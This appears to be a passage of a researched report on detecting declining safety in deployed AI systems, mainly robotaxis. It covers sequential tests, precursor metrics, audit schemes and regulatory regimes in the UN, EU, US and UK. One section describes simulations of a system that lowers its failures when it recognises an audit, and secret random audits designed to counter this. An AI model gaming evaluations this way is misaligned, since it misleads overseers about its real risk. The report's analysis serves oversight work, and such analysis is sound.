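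Saparning argues that separate thresholds and mandatory evidence would make the scores harder to manipulate. They would stop a provider from offsetting one bad score with four good ones, but the provider could still optimise each score without making the system safer. Choosing the numbers is a harder problem. Saparning gives no agreed way to rate a system's alignment or its effect on third parties from 0 to 100, and reports no trial of the scheme. The signed, expiring certificate does not depend on these scores, so a regulator could attach one to an existing approval or to a verdict reached by ETSI's method.

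## How much operation does it take to detect that a system has become less safe?

A permit that lapses when injuries rise works only if the authority can distinguish a real rise from chance. Suppose the example taxis drive 50 million miles a year and normally have one injury crash per million miles, or about one a week. In about one week in 14, the fleet would have three or more by chance. An authority that stopped the taxis after every such week would stop them about four times a year without good reason. If it waited for much stronger evidence, more people could get hurt in the meantime.

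### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm for a single look at the data. Suppose the authority sets this limit at 1% and tests each week's crashes separately. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

Testing the running total reduces the chance of a false alarm, because each week's total contains most of the same data as the last. But every additional check still adds to that chance. With ten evenly spaced checks on a growing set of data, and a false-alarm limit of 5% for each check, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 19%. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is eventually certain.

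### A test that allows constant checking

A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often someone looks. It compares two explanations of the data: that the taxis still have one injury crash per million miles, or that they now have two. As each new piece of data arrives, the analyst calculates how much more likely it is under the second explanation than under the first. Multiplying these results together gives a running figure called the likelihood ratio. For k injury crashes in m million miles, it is

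L = 2ᵏ × e^(−m)

L starts at 1. Each crash doubles it, and each million miles of driving divides it by e, or about 2.7. To keep the chance of a false alarm, α, at or below 1%, the analyst raises the alarm when L reaches 1/α, which is 100. Twenty crashes in 9 million miles would raise the alarm, because 2²⁰ × e^(−9) ≈ 129, but 19 would not.

The limit works because L behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting that the fleet has become worse. If the fleet has not changed, the bets are fair, so such gamblers end with one dollar on average. If more than one in 100 of them reached 100 dollars and stopped there, the average would be above one dollar. The chance that L ever reaches 100 when the fleet has not changed is therefore at most 1%.

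If injury crashes really do double to two per million miles, the logarithm of L rises in each million miles by an average of

2 × ln 2 − 1 ≈ 0.386

ln L has to reach ln 100 ≈ 4.605, so the average distance to the alarm is 4.605 / 0.386 ≈ 12 million miles, or about three months for the taxis. The true figure is slightly higher because the last crash usually takes L past 100. By then the fleet would have had about 24 injury crashes, 12 more than at the old rate.

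The same arithmetic applies to deaths, with 100 million miles in place of one million. If deaths double from 1 to 2 per 100 million miles, the alarm takes about 1.2 billion miles, or 24 years, to go off. Accepting a 10% chance of a false alarm would only halve the wait, to 12 years.

The table shows how the wait depends on the size of the rise, with a false-alarm limit of 1% and a test designed for each size.

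| True rise | Injury crashes, from 1 per million miles | Deaths, from 1 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 245 million miles, 4.9 years | 24.5 billion miles, 490 years |
| 50% | 43 million miles, 10 months | 4.3 billion miles, 85 years |
| 100% | 12 million miles, 3 months | 1.2 billion miles, 24 years |
| 200% | 3.6 million miles, 26 days | 360 million miles, 7 years |

Nobody knows in advance how much the crash rate will rise. A test designed to detect a doubling may never detect a 40% rise, because the likelihood ratio L then falls more between crashes than the crashes raise it. The analyst can run tests for several sizes of rise and average their likelihood ratios, which keeps the same limit on false alarms.

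A long safe record also delays detection. After one good year, L would be about 2 in 10 million, and a doubling that began then would take about a year to detect instead of three months. One remedy is to reset L to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test then responds quickly, but it no longer limits the chance of a false alarm over the fleet's whole life. Another is to start a new test with each software release. With six releases a year and a 1% limit for each, the chance of a false alarm could reach about 6% a year.

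### Counting near misses and hard braking

Counting something more frequent than injuries would shorten the wait. Suppose the taxis brake hard once every 1,000 miles. By the same formula, a doubling of that rate would show up after about 12,000 miles, which the fleet drives in about two hours. A 10% rise would take only a week to detect. However, hard braking comes in clusters, because one icy morning can affect hundreds of taxis. The test would need to allow for this, or it would raise too many false alarms.

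A precursor is useful only if it predicts harm. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on stretches of road in California and Virginia. Most of the team work at Google, which supplied the braking data from its Android Auto platform. Hard braking occurred on about 18 times as many stretches as reported crashes did. Stretches with more hard braking also had higher crash rates, after the team allowed for road type, ramps and number of lanes. At one freeway merge near San Francisco, drivers braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the average Californian freeway, and police had recorded more than 80 crashes there in ten years.

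The link between hard braking and crashes was much weaker in California than in Virginia. If the model uses natural logarithms, its coefficients mean that a doubling of hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. A regulator could not use one state's figures to predict how many injuries would accompany a rise in hard braking in the other.

The study also compares roads, whereas a permit depends on whether a particular system has changed. The braking data came from September 2025 and the crash data from the preceding years, so the study mainly picks up lasting features such as a badly designed junction. It does not show that a driver who starts braking harder becomes more dangerous.

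For driverless taxis, the rate of hard braking could be a misleading measure of safety. A new software version that reacts more cautiously to pedestrians might brake hard more often and hit fewer of them. If a version failed to detect some pedestrians, it would not brake for them, so the hard-braking rate could fall even though the taxis had become more dangerous.

Near misses are also hard to interpret. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that, except at very low values, there is no agreed time to collision below which an encounter counts as dangerous. Many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to spare end safely. Statisticians can apply extreme value theory to the closest near misses to estimate how often the rarest encounters would become crashes. But the estimate depends on assumptions about the pattern among those near misses, which are hard to check without crash data.

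Precursors such as hard braking are therefore a better reason to investigate a system than to suspend it automatically. If hard braking rises by 10% within a week of an update, engineers can review the clips and find out why. An operator with many software versions could also test whether those with more hard braking later had more injury crashes, which would be much better evidence than comparing roads.

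### When the right answer comes late or not at all

The calculations above assume that every injury crash enters the data immediately. If injury reports take two months to arrive, the three-month wait becomes five. Other errors may never enter the data. A taxi that fails to detect a pedestrian but hits no one produces no crash report, so somebody has to review the recording and supply the correct answer, called a label.

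In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas designed sequential tests for systems whose labels are incomplete or arrive late in batches. Unlike the population stability index, the tests measure the system's errors, so harmless changes in its inputs don't trigger them. But the tests need true labels, which are slow and expensive for people to produce.

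*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor risk with fewer human labels. A second AI model labels most of the data, and a small human-labelled sample is used to correct its mistakes.

Suppose this second model reviews 15,000 clips from the taxis and finds a missed pedestrian in 5% of them. People then review another 1,000 clips and find one in 6%, while the model finds one in only 4.5% of the same clips. The model is missing some errors, so the analyst adds the difference to its first result:

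5% + (6% − 4.5%) = 6.5%

Because the human sample corrects the bias, Zhang and colleagues can prove a limit on false alarms however bad the second model is. Poor automatic labels only delay the alarm. But the correction depends on people reviewing a random sample. If they watched only clips saved around hard braking, the correction could be wrong for the rest of the footage.

The gain in their experiments was modest. In one, they gradually added noise to a classifier's input images. Each step provided one true label and 15 automatic labels. The average error passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for one that used only the true labels. A monitor without any true labels had not raised an alarm by the end of the experiment. In a test on a language model that answers questions, the new method cut the delay from about 250 steps to 220.

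Zhang and colleagues allowed a false-alarm chance of up to 25% in most of these experiments, which would be far too high if an alarm could suspend a permit. They also track the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline, as it does with L.

### What Waymo's record can settle

The largest published comparison comes from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most.

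| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The published reductions imply about 183, 80 and 3 Waymo crashes respectively. The intervals follow from those counts if one treats the human rates as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. The last interval is the widest because it is based on three crashes. That count could rise, since Waymo marks a crash's severity as "unknown" when it has not obtained the police report in time.

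The human rates are uncertain too. Waymo assumes that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police and raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Some outcomes are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it does not report a separate figure for them. Among crashes that set off an airbag, the differences for head-on crashes (9, compared with 13 expected from human drivers) and secondary crashes (19, compared with 30) are not statistically significant.

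In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, road-safety researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide a check from outside the company. Using federal crash reports and about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, they found 68% fewer crashes than among human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%). There were 81% fewer crashes with nonfatal injuries (interval: 68% to 89%), partly because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk.

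The results for particular kinds of crashes are much less certain. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, and its rate was somewhere between 62% lower than the human rate and 3.7 times the human rate. It had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. Even at the human rate, Waymo would have had about a one in three chance of having none.

A single death can also be hard to interpret. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news article on tucson.com, describes the only fatal crash involving a Waymo in federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell into the road and was hit by another driver, who fled. In a test based on deaths, this crash would double L, even though the taxi was the vehicle struck.

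The published comparison also pools all software versions, so it cannot show whether last month's version was worse than the one before. The sequential test could, but it would need about 18 million miles to detect a doubling of Waymo's injury rate. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so this would take a little over a month. Detecting a doubling of the serious injury rate would take about five years.

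Twice Waymo's rate of serious injuries would still be about 90% below the human rate, so that five-year wait is less alarming than it looks. A rise to the human rate would show up in roughly three weeks. Monitoring a system against its own record takes longest when the system is very safe. The authority therefore needs to decide whether the permit should lapse when the taxis become less safe than they were, or only when they become less safe than human drivers.

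All of these tests need data on mileage as well as crashes. Teoh and colleagues could study only Waymo because the other companies published little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. They also had to read hundreds of crash descriptions to judge which incidents a person would have reported to the police. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow and recommend monthly mileage reports for each location.

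Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the types of crash that different fleets have, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files federal reports. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's for junction crashes and single-vehicle crashes. But this comparison would not reveal a doubling of every type of crash, because the mix would stay the same.

### A failure rate with an expiry date

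Even a good test does little for a conformity scheme if the certificate does not state what the system must achieve. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that a certificate state a failure rate, the exact configuration, the mix of situations, the level of confidence, and the date or number of tasks after which the certificate expires. A certificate for the taxis might state with 97.5% confidence that one software version misses fewer than 5% of pedestrians on a given mix of lit and unlit streets, and expire after three months. It would also end if the software changed or a monitor raised an alarm, and a named fallback would take over.

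deVadoss supports the proposal with mathematical proofs and simulations. All the numerical evidence is synthetic, so the figures below show how the rules behave under chosen assumptions and do not describe any real AI system.

In most of the simulations, an auditor checks 400 cases and passes the system if it fails in 11 or fewer. A company could cheat by declaring an easier mix of situations than its system encounters. deVadoss proposes comparing the declared mix with actual traffic and fining the company for the difference. A large enough fine keeps the hidden extra failures small, though no finite fine guarantees complete honesty.

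A system could also behave better when it recognises an audit, as Volkswagen's cars did. To counter this, deVadoss proposes auditing live traffic at random. Before operation starts, the auditor secretly chooses which cases to check and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. The commitment hides the list but stops the auditor from changing it later. Because the system cannot identify which cases will be checked, it cannot treat them differently.

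In the simulation, a system has a true failure rate of 6%, above the 5% limit, but can cut its failures by 60% whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, it passes a conventional audit 74% of the time. With the secret selection, it passes 0.2% of the time. The method requires independent people to judge the outcomes, and the system must not be able to detect when they are reviewing a case.

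Random audits work well for fairly common errors, such as missed detections. An audit of 400 cases that finds no failures can only rule out failure rates above about 0.9%, so it is no use for measuring deaths.

A random audit needs a large sample to detect failures that mainly affect a small group. Suppose 1% of the pedestrians the taxis meet use wheelchairs, and the taxis fail to detect 15% of them but only 2% of everyone else. An audit of 400 pedestrians would include about four wheelchair users, and the taxis would pass it 85% of the time. In deVadoss's example, a reliable check of the group needs 312 of its members, so a random audit would have to cover 31,200 pedestrians. An auditor with software that picked out wheelchair users could have people review only those 312, provided the software did not overlook the same people as the taxis.

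If a company can keep applying after each withdrawal, an unacceptable system may eventually pass by luck. An error budget limits the total chance of this. The regulator might allow 5% overall, with 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The later audits become so strict that even acceptable systems fail. In a simulation with 24 attempts, only 21% of acceptable systems passed under this rule. When the same 5% limit applied to every attempt, 94% of them passed, but at least one unacceptable system also passed in 23% of the runs.

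A third rule, called alpha-investing, returns some of the budget after each successful audit. It passed 92% of acceptable systems. It limits the expected share of certificates that are wrong, but not the chance of issuing any wrong certificate, which was 34% in the simulation. A regulator could reasonably accept that risk for a shopping assistant. But one wrong certificate for a taxi fleet could kill people, so the stricter rule may be the better choice there if the company can submit more data for later audits.

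deVadoss also warns against judging monitoring only by the number of system failures. Suppose a deteriorating system fails in 20% of tasks, while human workers who can replace it fail in 1%. Withdrawing the system prevents 0.19 failures per task, so it is worthwhile only if using the workers costs less than 0.19 of a failure. A report that counts failures alone would favour withdrawal however much the replacement cost.

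Suspending a robotaxi service may also move passengers to a more dangerous form of transport. If Waymo's injury crashes doubled to 1.34 per million miles, the rate would still be about a third of the human rate. If the authority stopped the service and passengers drove themselves, the service's crash count would fall to zero, but total injuries would rise. Reverting to the previous software version would often be better than suspension, so a permit should allow for that first.

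### Estimating where the risk comes from

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, criticise prediction-powered monitoring and similar methods because engineers cannot tell from an alarm what to repair. Their framework estimates how much the data, the hardware and the model each contribute to a system's risk.

CENTRY predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and looks for changes in the three sources that could explain the difference. It keeps an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for each source and updates both as data arrive. Each source has a risk budget. If the estimated hardware risk exceeds its budget, for example, CENTRY can restrict use of that hardware. It can learn which behaviour points to which cause by training on past cases that investigators have explained.

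The method works only if different causes affect the taxi's behaviour differently, and dirty lenses and a weak vision network may affect it in similar ways. Banerjee and Raju prove that the method can find the source under favourable conditions, including independent observations and a change in only one source. If the change is as large as the random noise in a single observation, about 53 observations are enough to choose between two causes with 99% confidence. If it is a tenth as large, the number rises to about 5,200.

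CENTRY also leaves out the surroundings when it divides risk among data, hardware and model, although Banerjee and Raju say users could add them as another source. Without that addition, CENTRY would have to assign the extra risk in the street-lamp example to the taxis themselves.

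## How do regulators of driverless vehicles tie permission to monitoring?

An authority that detects a rise in injuries also needs the legal power to act on it. If a vehicle needs an approval or permit to drive, the authority can restrict or revoke that permission. Otherwise, the authority usually has to open an investigation and show that the vehicle is defective.

The UN and EU rules rely on approvals, and California relies on permits. The US federal government requires neither for most vehicles, so it depends mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls.

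### Two UN instruments

The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types under a 1958 agreement and recognise one another's approvals. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UNECE reports that twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, and three abstained.

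Neither text binds manufacturers by itself yet. Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before late January 2027, because the objection period began only when the United Nations notified governments on 30 July. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after its report. Even once the regulation is in force, a country may accept it but postpone applying it.

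The global regulation takes effect through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give written reasons if it cannot. The law firm Sidley Austin says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, though the text may influence what American regulators regard as good evidence of safety.

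### How the audit, safety case and monitoring fit together

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how the UN's draft global regulation divides the evidence into three parts. An audit examines the company, the safety case covers the vehicle, and in-service monitoring checks both against what happens on the road.

From development until after deployment, the manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities through which it controls risk. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests before it accepts the safety case. After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and use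 the results to improve its hazard analysis.

Suppose the maker of the example taxis claims in its safety case that they reliably detect cyclists at night. Before approval, the authority examines the tests supporting this claim and audits the company's process for finding and correcting missed detections. A year later, a taxi hits a cyclist it did not detect, and investigators find 30 earlier misses that the company had not followed up. The collision casts doubt on the safety case. The ignored misses also cast doubt on the safety management system, which would give the authority reason to question the company's other claims, since they depend on the same process.

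Regulation No. 185 still requires approval first, so a manufacturer cannot skip the safety case by promising to collect data later.

The rules set no injury rate at which an approval fails. According to Sidley, the draft global regulation has qualitative requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have each manufacturer explain how it defines and applies that benchmark, taking national differences into account.

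Letting manufacturers choose their own benchmarks allows the same rules to cover a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry. But two manufacturers could choose different benchmarks, and an authority that wanted to stop a fleet would have to argue about the benchmark as well as the data. Regulators could avoid much of that argument if the approved safety case specified the failure rate the manufacturer has promised not to exceed.

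### What manufacturers must report

Manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an article on Connected Automated Driving, a European information site about automated vehicles. An annex to Regulation No. 185 sorts reportable occurrences by type of report. According to UNECE, the guidance drafters have prepared templates for short-term and periodic reports. Short-term reports can alert an authority to a single serious event, and periodic reports can reveal patterns across the fleet.

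The guidance work discusses several kinds of occurrence:

- failure to meet the regulation's driving requirements
- operation outside the operational design domain
- failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder after a fault
- maintenance and repair problems, for example when a garage ignores the manufacturer's repair instructions.

Only some of these failures involve a crash. A taxi that stops in a live traffic lane after a fault may hurt nobody, but its fallback did not work if it was supposed to reach the hard shoulder. The draft guidance treats such a stop as a failure if the vehicle does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. A vague safety case could therefore leave the manufacturer with fewer failures to report.

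GlobalAutoRegs reports a proposal to delete "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the driving requirements. A driverless taxi that another driver hits from behind at a red light may have met every requirement. Authorities would still need to know about the crash, because a fleet whose vehicles brake unpredictably might be hit from behind unusually often.

The drafters also had to clarify how an event data recorder's trigger relates to a "critical" occurrence. The recorder may not trigger when a car hits a pedestrian, so using the trigger as the only test could leave some of the worst crashes out of the reports.

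### From a report to a remedy

Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would analyse every occurrence, but they would not have to identify a corrective action or carry out every remedy they had identified before closing a case. This is sensible when a taxi is struck at a red light, but riskier when the manufacturer decides that a rare failure is too expensive to fix. The authority should therefore see the reasons for closing serious cases.

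The authority's assessor can also test a vehicle to check the manufacturer's evidence. Under a procedure proposed to UNECE, if the test suggests that the vehicle does not meet the rules, the manufacturer repeats it. If the second result matches the first, the manufacturer develops a remedy and provides evidence that it works. If the results differ, the two sides discuss why and agree on the next steps. The procedure protects manufacturers from a badly run test, but it could take a long time, and the vehicles remain on the road in the meantime.

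UN vehicle regulations normally allow the authority that granted an approval to withdraw it if the vehicles no longer conform. But withdrawal mainly stops the sale of new vehicles, and stopping those already in service usually requires national law. A UK paper from October 2026 describes "remote termination", a technical way to stop vehicles in service by disabling their automated driving features until someone lifts the restriction. An authority that can order remote termination could stop 1,000 taxis within minutes, provided they first reach a safe place.

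An approval granted in one country can also be valid in others, so the authority that receives a crash report may not be in the country where the crash happened. A proposal to amend the older regulation on automated lane keeping, described by GlobalAutoRegs, would give approval authorities 14 days to enter information about remedial action in a shared database. Authorities elsewhere could then check whether the same fault affects vehicles on their own roads.

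Industry associations have raised a related problem with certificates for safety management systems. One company's system may support the approval of several vehicle types, perhaps by different authorities. If one authority challenges the certificate, the effect on the other approvals is unclear. Cancelling every approval could stop safe vehicles from operating, but leaving them all in place would make the audit nearly meaningless. An authority could instead require the company to show whether the failed process affected each vehicle type's safety case.

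### Rules that are still changing

Authorities may start using Regulation No. 185 before they have final guidance. The forum is due to consider adopting the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). That is about two months after the regulation could enter into force. UNECE notes that the document covers reporting thresholds and templates but adds no obligations. Countries could therefore apply the regulation differently at first.

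The UK has identified requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment method, and assessment methods that have no matching requirement. A working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments on topics including in-service reporting, system updates and "leading" metrics such as near misses. The European Commission has already proposed changes to the provisions on safety management and in-service reporting, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

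Updates to AI models are particularly difficult to regulate. The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", under which authorities would oversee a company's processes for data, training, testing, changes and monitoring, partly to avoid requiring a new approval for every model update. This would allow faster fixes, but a well-run process can still produce a bad model. Releasing each update to a small part of the fleet first and comparing its failures with those of the previous version would be safer.

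### The EU's limit on numbers

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Their recitals, on EUR-Lex, call for a safety management system and for documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime.

The EU also limits how many vehicles can be exposed to an untested problem. Driverless vehicles have reached the market under a small-series scheme capped at 1,500 registrations of each type a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The Commission considers it possible to lift the cap first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Its March 2026 rules added technical requirements and test scenarios for that use. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these tests, so vehicles face stricter checks before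 deployment than they would under monitoring alone.

A cap on fleet size works well with monitoring because it limits harm while evidence accumulates. If 1,500 taxis drive as much as those in the example fleet, they cover 75 million miles a year. At a normal rate of one injury crash per million miles, a sequential test would detect a doubling in about two months. Detecting a doubling of deaths from one per 100 million miles would take 16 years. An authority could raise the cap in steps as the injury data come in, but it would need other evidence about deaths.

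### California's staged permits

California gives permission in stages: first for tests with a safety driver, then for tests without one, and finally for commercial deployment. Its April 2026 rules require 500,000 miles in each test phase for heavy vehicles and 50,000 for light ones.

The higher mileage makes the lorry tests more informative. If a company's lorries completed a million test miles over the two phases without a crash, the company could rule out, at 95% confidence, crash rates above about one per 333,000 miles. That limit is about 1.6 times the human crash rate in Kalra and Paddock's figures, while the limit for light vehicles is about 16 times the human rate. The comparison is rough because their human rate covers all kinds of vehicle.

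Companies must also report system failures, immobilisations and hard braking. An immobilised taxi may block a fire engine without causing a collision, so crash counts alone would not reveal the problem. For driverless cars, reports of system failures are more useful than the older practice of counting how often a safety driver took over, since there is no driver.

California does not suspend a permit automatically when hard braking rises, which is sensible because a rise does not always mean more danger.

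Police also provide evidence. Under California's AB 1777, which took effect in July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic law can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must pass to the state's DMV. These notices can reveal problems that the vehicle's own software did not detect.

The DMV can act on incomplete evidence more easily because it can restrict a fleet without suspending its permit. In the sequential test for the example taxis, if injury crashes have doubled, the likelihood ratio reaches 10 after about 6 million miles and 100 after about 12 million. The DMV's powers would allow it to end night-time service at a ratio of 10, after about six weeks, and suspend the permit only at 100. California has not adopted these thresholds.

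### Federal reporting without a general permit

The main US federal monitoring rule is NHTSA's Standing General Order on crashes. NHTSA says the order is meant to provide enough information to identify crashes that need further investigation. It covers manufacturers and operators of automated driving systems and of cars with advanced driver assistance, which still need a human driver.

The version that took effect in June 2025 reduced some of the earlier duties. Companies have five days to report a serious crash, whereas earlier versions required a first report within one day. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. The duty applies if the automated system was in use at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the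 property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

A five-day reporting deadline is fast enough for tracking crash rates over months, but slow if a software fault could cause the same crash again the next day. A short notice within a day would let NHTSA ask for data before the operator deletes them, and a fuller report could follow so that investigators would not have to guess at the cause.

The order also doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a company's crash rate. This is why Teoh and colleagues could study only Waymo.

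Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some crash details from the public as confidential business information, including the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for). NHTSA still receives these details, but without them outside researchers cannot tell whether a cluster of crashes followed an update or happened outside that domain. Companies have legitimate secrets, but a version number does not seem to need the same protection as source code. Even a code name for each version would let researchers compare crashes before and after an update.

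A company can also report only the crashes it learns about. A connected taxi can send data immediately, whereas the maker of a privately owned car may hear about a crash only when the owner complains. A company with better telemetry may therefore report more crashes even if its vehicles are no more dangerous.

Under the order, NHTSA has no operating permit it can suspend, but it can use the reports to open an investigation and seek a recall, as it did with Cruise. The agency is also preparing voluntary guidance, with planned chapters on data reporting and continuous safety monitoring. Companies can comment until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace many state rules with a federal framework.

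### The exemption for Zoox

NHTSA has more control when a vehicle needs an exemption from the federal safety standards, because US law lets it attach conditions to the temporary exemptions it grants. Many of the standards were written for cars with a human driver, whereas the robotaxi built by Zoox, an Amazon company, has no steering wheel or pedals.

Under the exemption that Zoox received in July 2026, NHTSA can issue operational authorisations that expand as the technology matures. For example, the agency could first allow a small fleet on slow city streets, then add faster roads after reviewing the fleet's record. This makes the federal system more like California's staged permits, because the company has to earn permission to operate more widely.

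NHTSA's power to set conditions through exemptions depends on the vehicle's design. A driverless taxi based on an ordinary car can keep its steering wheel and pedals, meet the existing standards and need no exemption. Two taxis with equally risky software could therefore face different federal conditions because only one has these controls. NHTSA would need broader legal powers to apply the same staged authorisation to both.

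### Great Britain's powers over vehicles in use

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government broader powers. In Great Britain, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives, and journeys without a person ready to take over also need a licensed operator.

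After authorisation, the transport secretary can require information from these companies, order them to correct a problem or compensate for harm, and fine them. The secretary can also change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant information. This offence addresses the type of omission seen in the Cruise case more directly than a general duty to report crashes does.

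The Act also requires the government to monitor authorised vehicles, assess their overall performance against the safety principles, and publish a report every year. Separate inspectors can investigate incidents to learn how to reduce risk, without deciding who was to blame. Companies may speak more openly to these inspectors, but the government must still be able to enforce the rules using evidence from other sources.

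Secondary legislation will set most of the detail, including what companies must report and when. In June 2025 the British government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. Until the full scheme operates, there will be no British evidence on whether its powers lead to faster or better decisions than California's do.

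### From legal duties to working systems

Legal powers are useful only if authorities can collect and interpret the data. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) described safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". The article presents CERTAIN, an EU-funded research project that is designing a system for in-service monitoring and reporting.

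CERTAIN proposes a system that uses real operating data throughout a vehicle's life to address the weaknesses of periodic technical inspections, the regular roadworthiness tests that many countries require. An inspector can check the brakes and tyres but learns little about how often the software misses pedestrians on dark streets, and the software may change the following week.

The project has drawn up technical requirements with help from manufacturers, approval authorities and earlier research projects. In April it was still preparing a report on governance and on how monitoring might fit into future inspections. These questions are harder than the technical ones because a shared data format does not determine who pays for the analysis, who can order a taxi off the road, or what happens when the manufacturer and the authority disagree.

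The table compares the main reporting systems. The details of the British scheme depend on regulations and on the conditions of each authorisation or licence.

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | How fast | What the authority can restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer | Critical and significant occurrences | In short-term or periodic reports, depending on the occurrence | The type approval |
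| California's permits | Manufacturer | System failures, immobilisations and hard braking | In regular reports and on request | Fleet size, area, hours or the whole permit |
| US crash-reporting order | Manufacturers and operators | Crashes in which the automated system was in use | Within five days if serious, otherwise monthly | Nothing under the order itself, though NHTSA can seek a recall |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised company and licensed operator | Safety information that the government requires | As regulations and conditions specify | The authorisation or the operator's licence |

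## How do the EU's AI Act and medical regulators combine approval with monitoring?

Driverless taxis fall mostly outside the EU's AI Act because vehicles have their own approval laws. The Act's main effect on them is that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules. The Act's duties apply directly to two groups of "high-risk" systems: those for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

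Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives an example of how the duties fit together. A company's AI system sorts patients arriving at a hospital's emergency department into high and low priority. It passes its tests, and the company licenses it to twelve healthcare institutions. A respiratory disease outbreak then hits older patients hardest, so the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The company retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce unfairness between age groups, and changes how the system explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, but many clinicians believe they are using a different system that needs a new assessment.

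### The assessment before sale

The Act distinguishes the provider, here the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, here the hospital that uses it. Under Article 43, the provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. The assessment covers risk management, data quality, accuracy, logging and human oversight, among other things.

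The provider carries out this assessment itself for recruitment software and most other listed uses. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*).

Emergency triage is also a listed use, but software that helps decide who gets treated first is usually a medical device too. Under the amended Article 43, a system in both groups goes through the procedure for the product. An outside notified body examines most medical software of this kind and checks the AI Act's requirements as part of that examination.

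A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years, and the body can suspend or withdraw it. A provider that assessed itself has no certificate to renew, so it has to repeat the assessment only if the system changes substantially.

### Duties during operation

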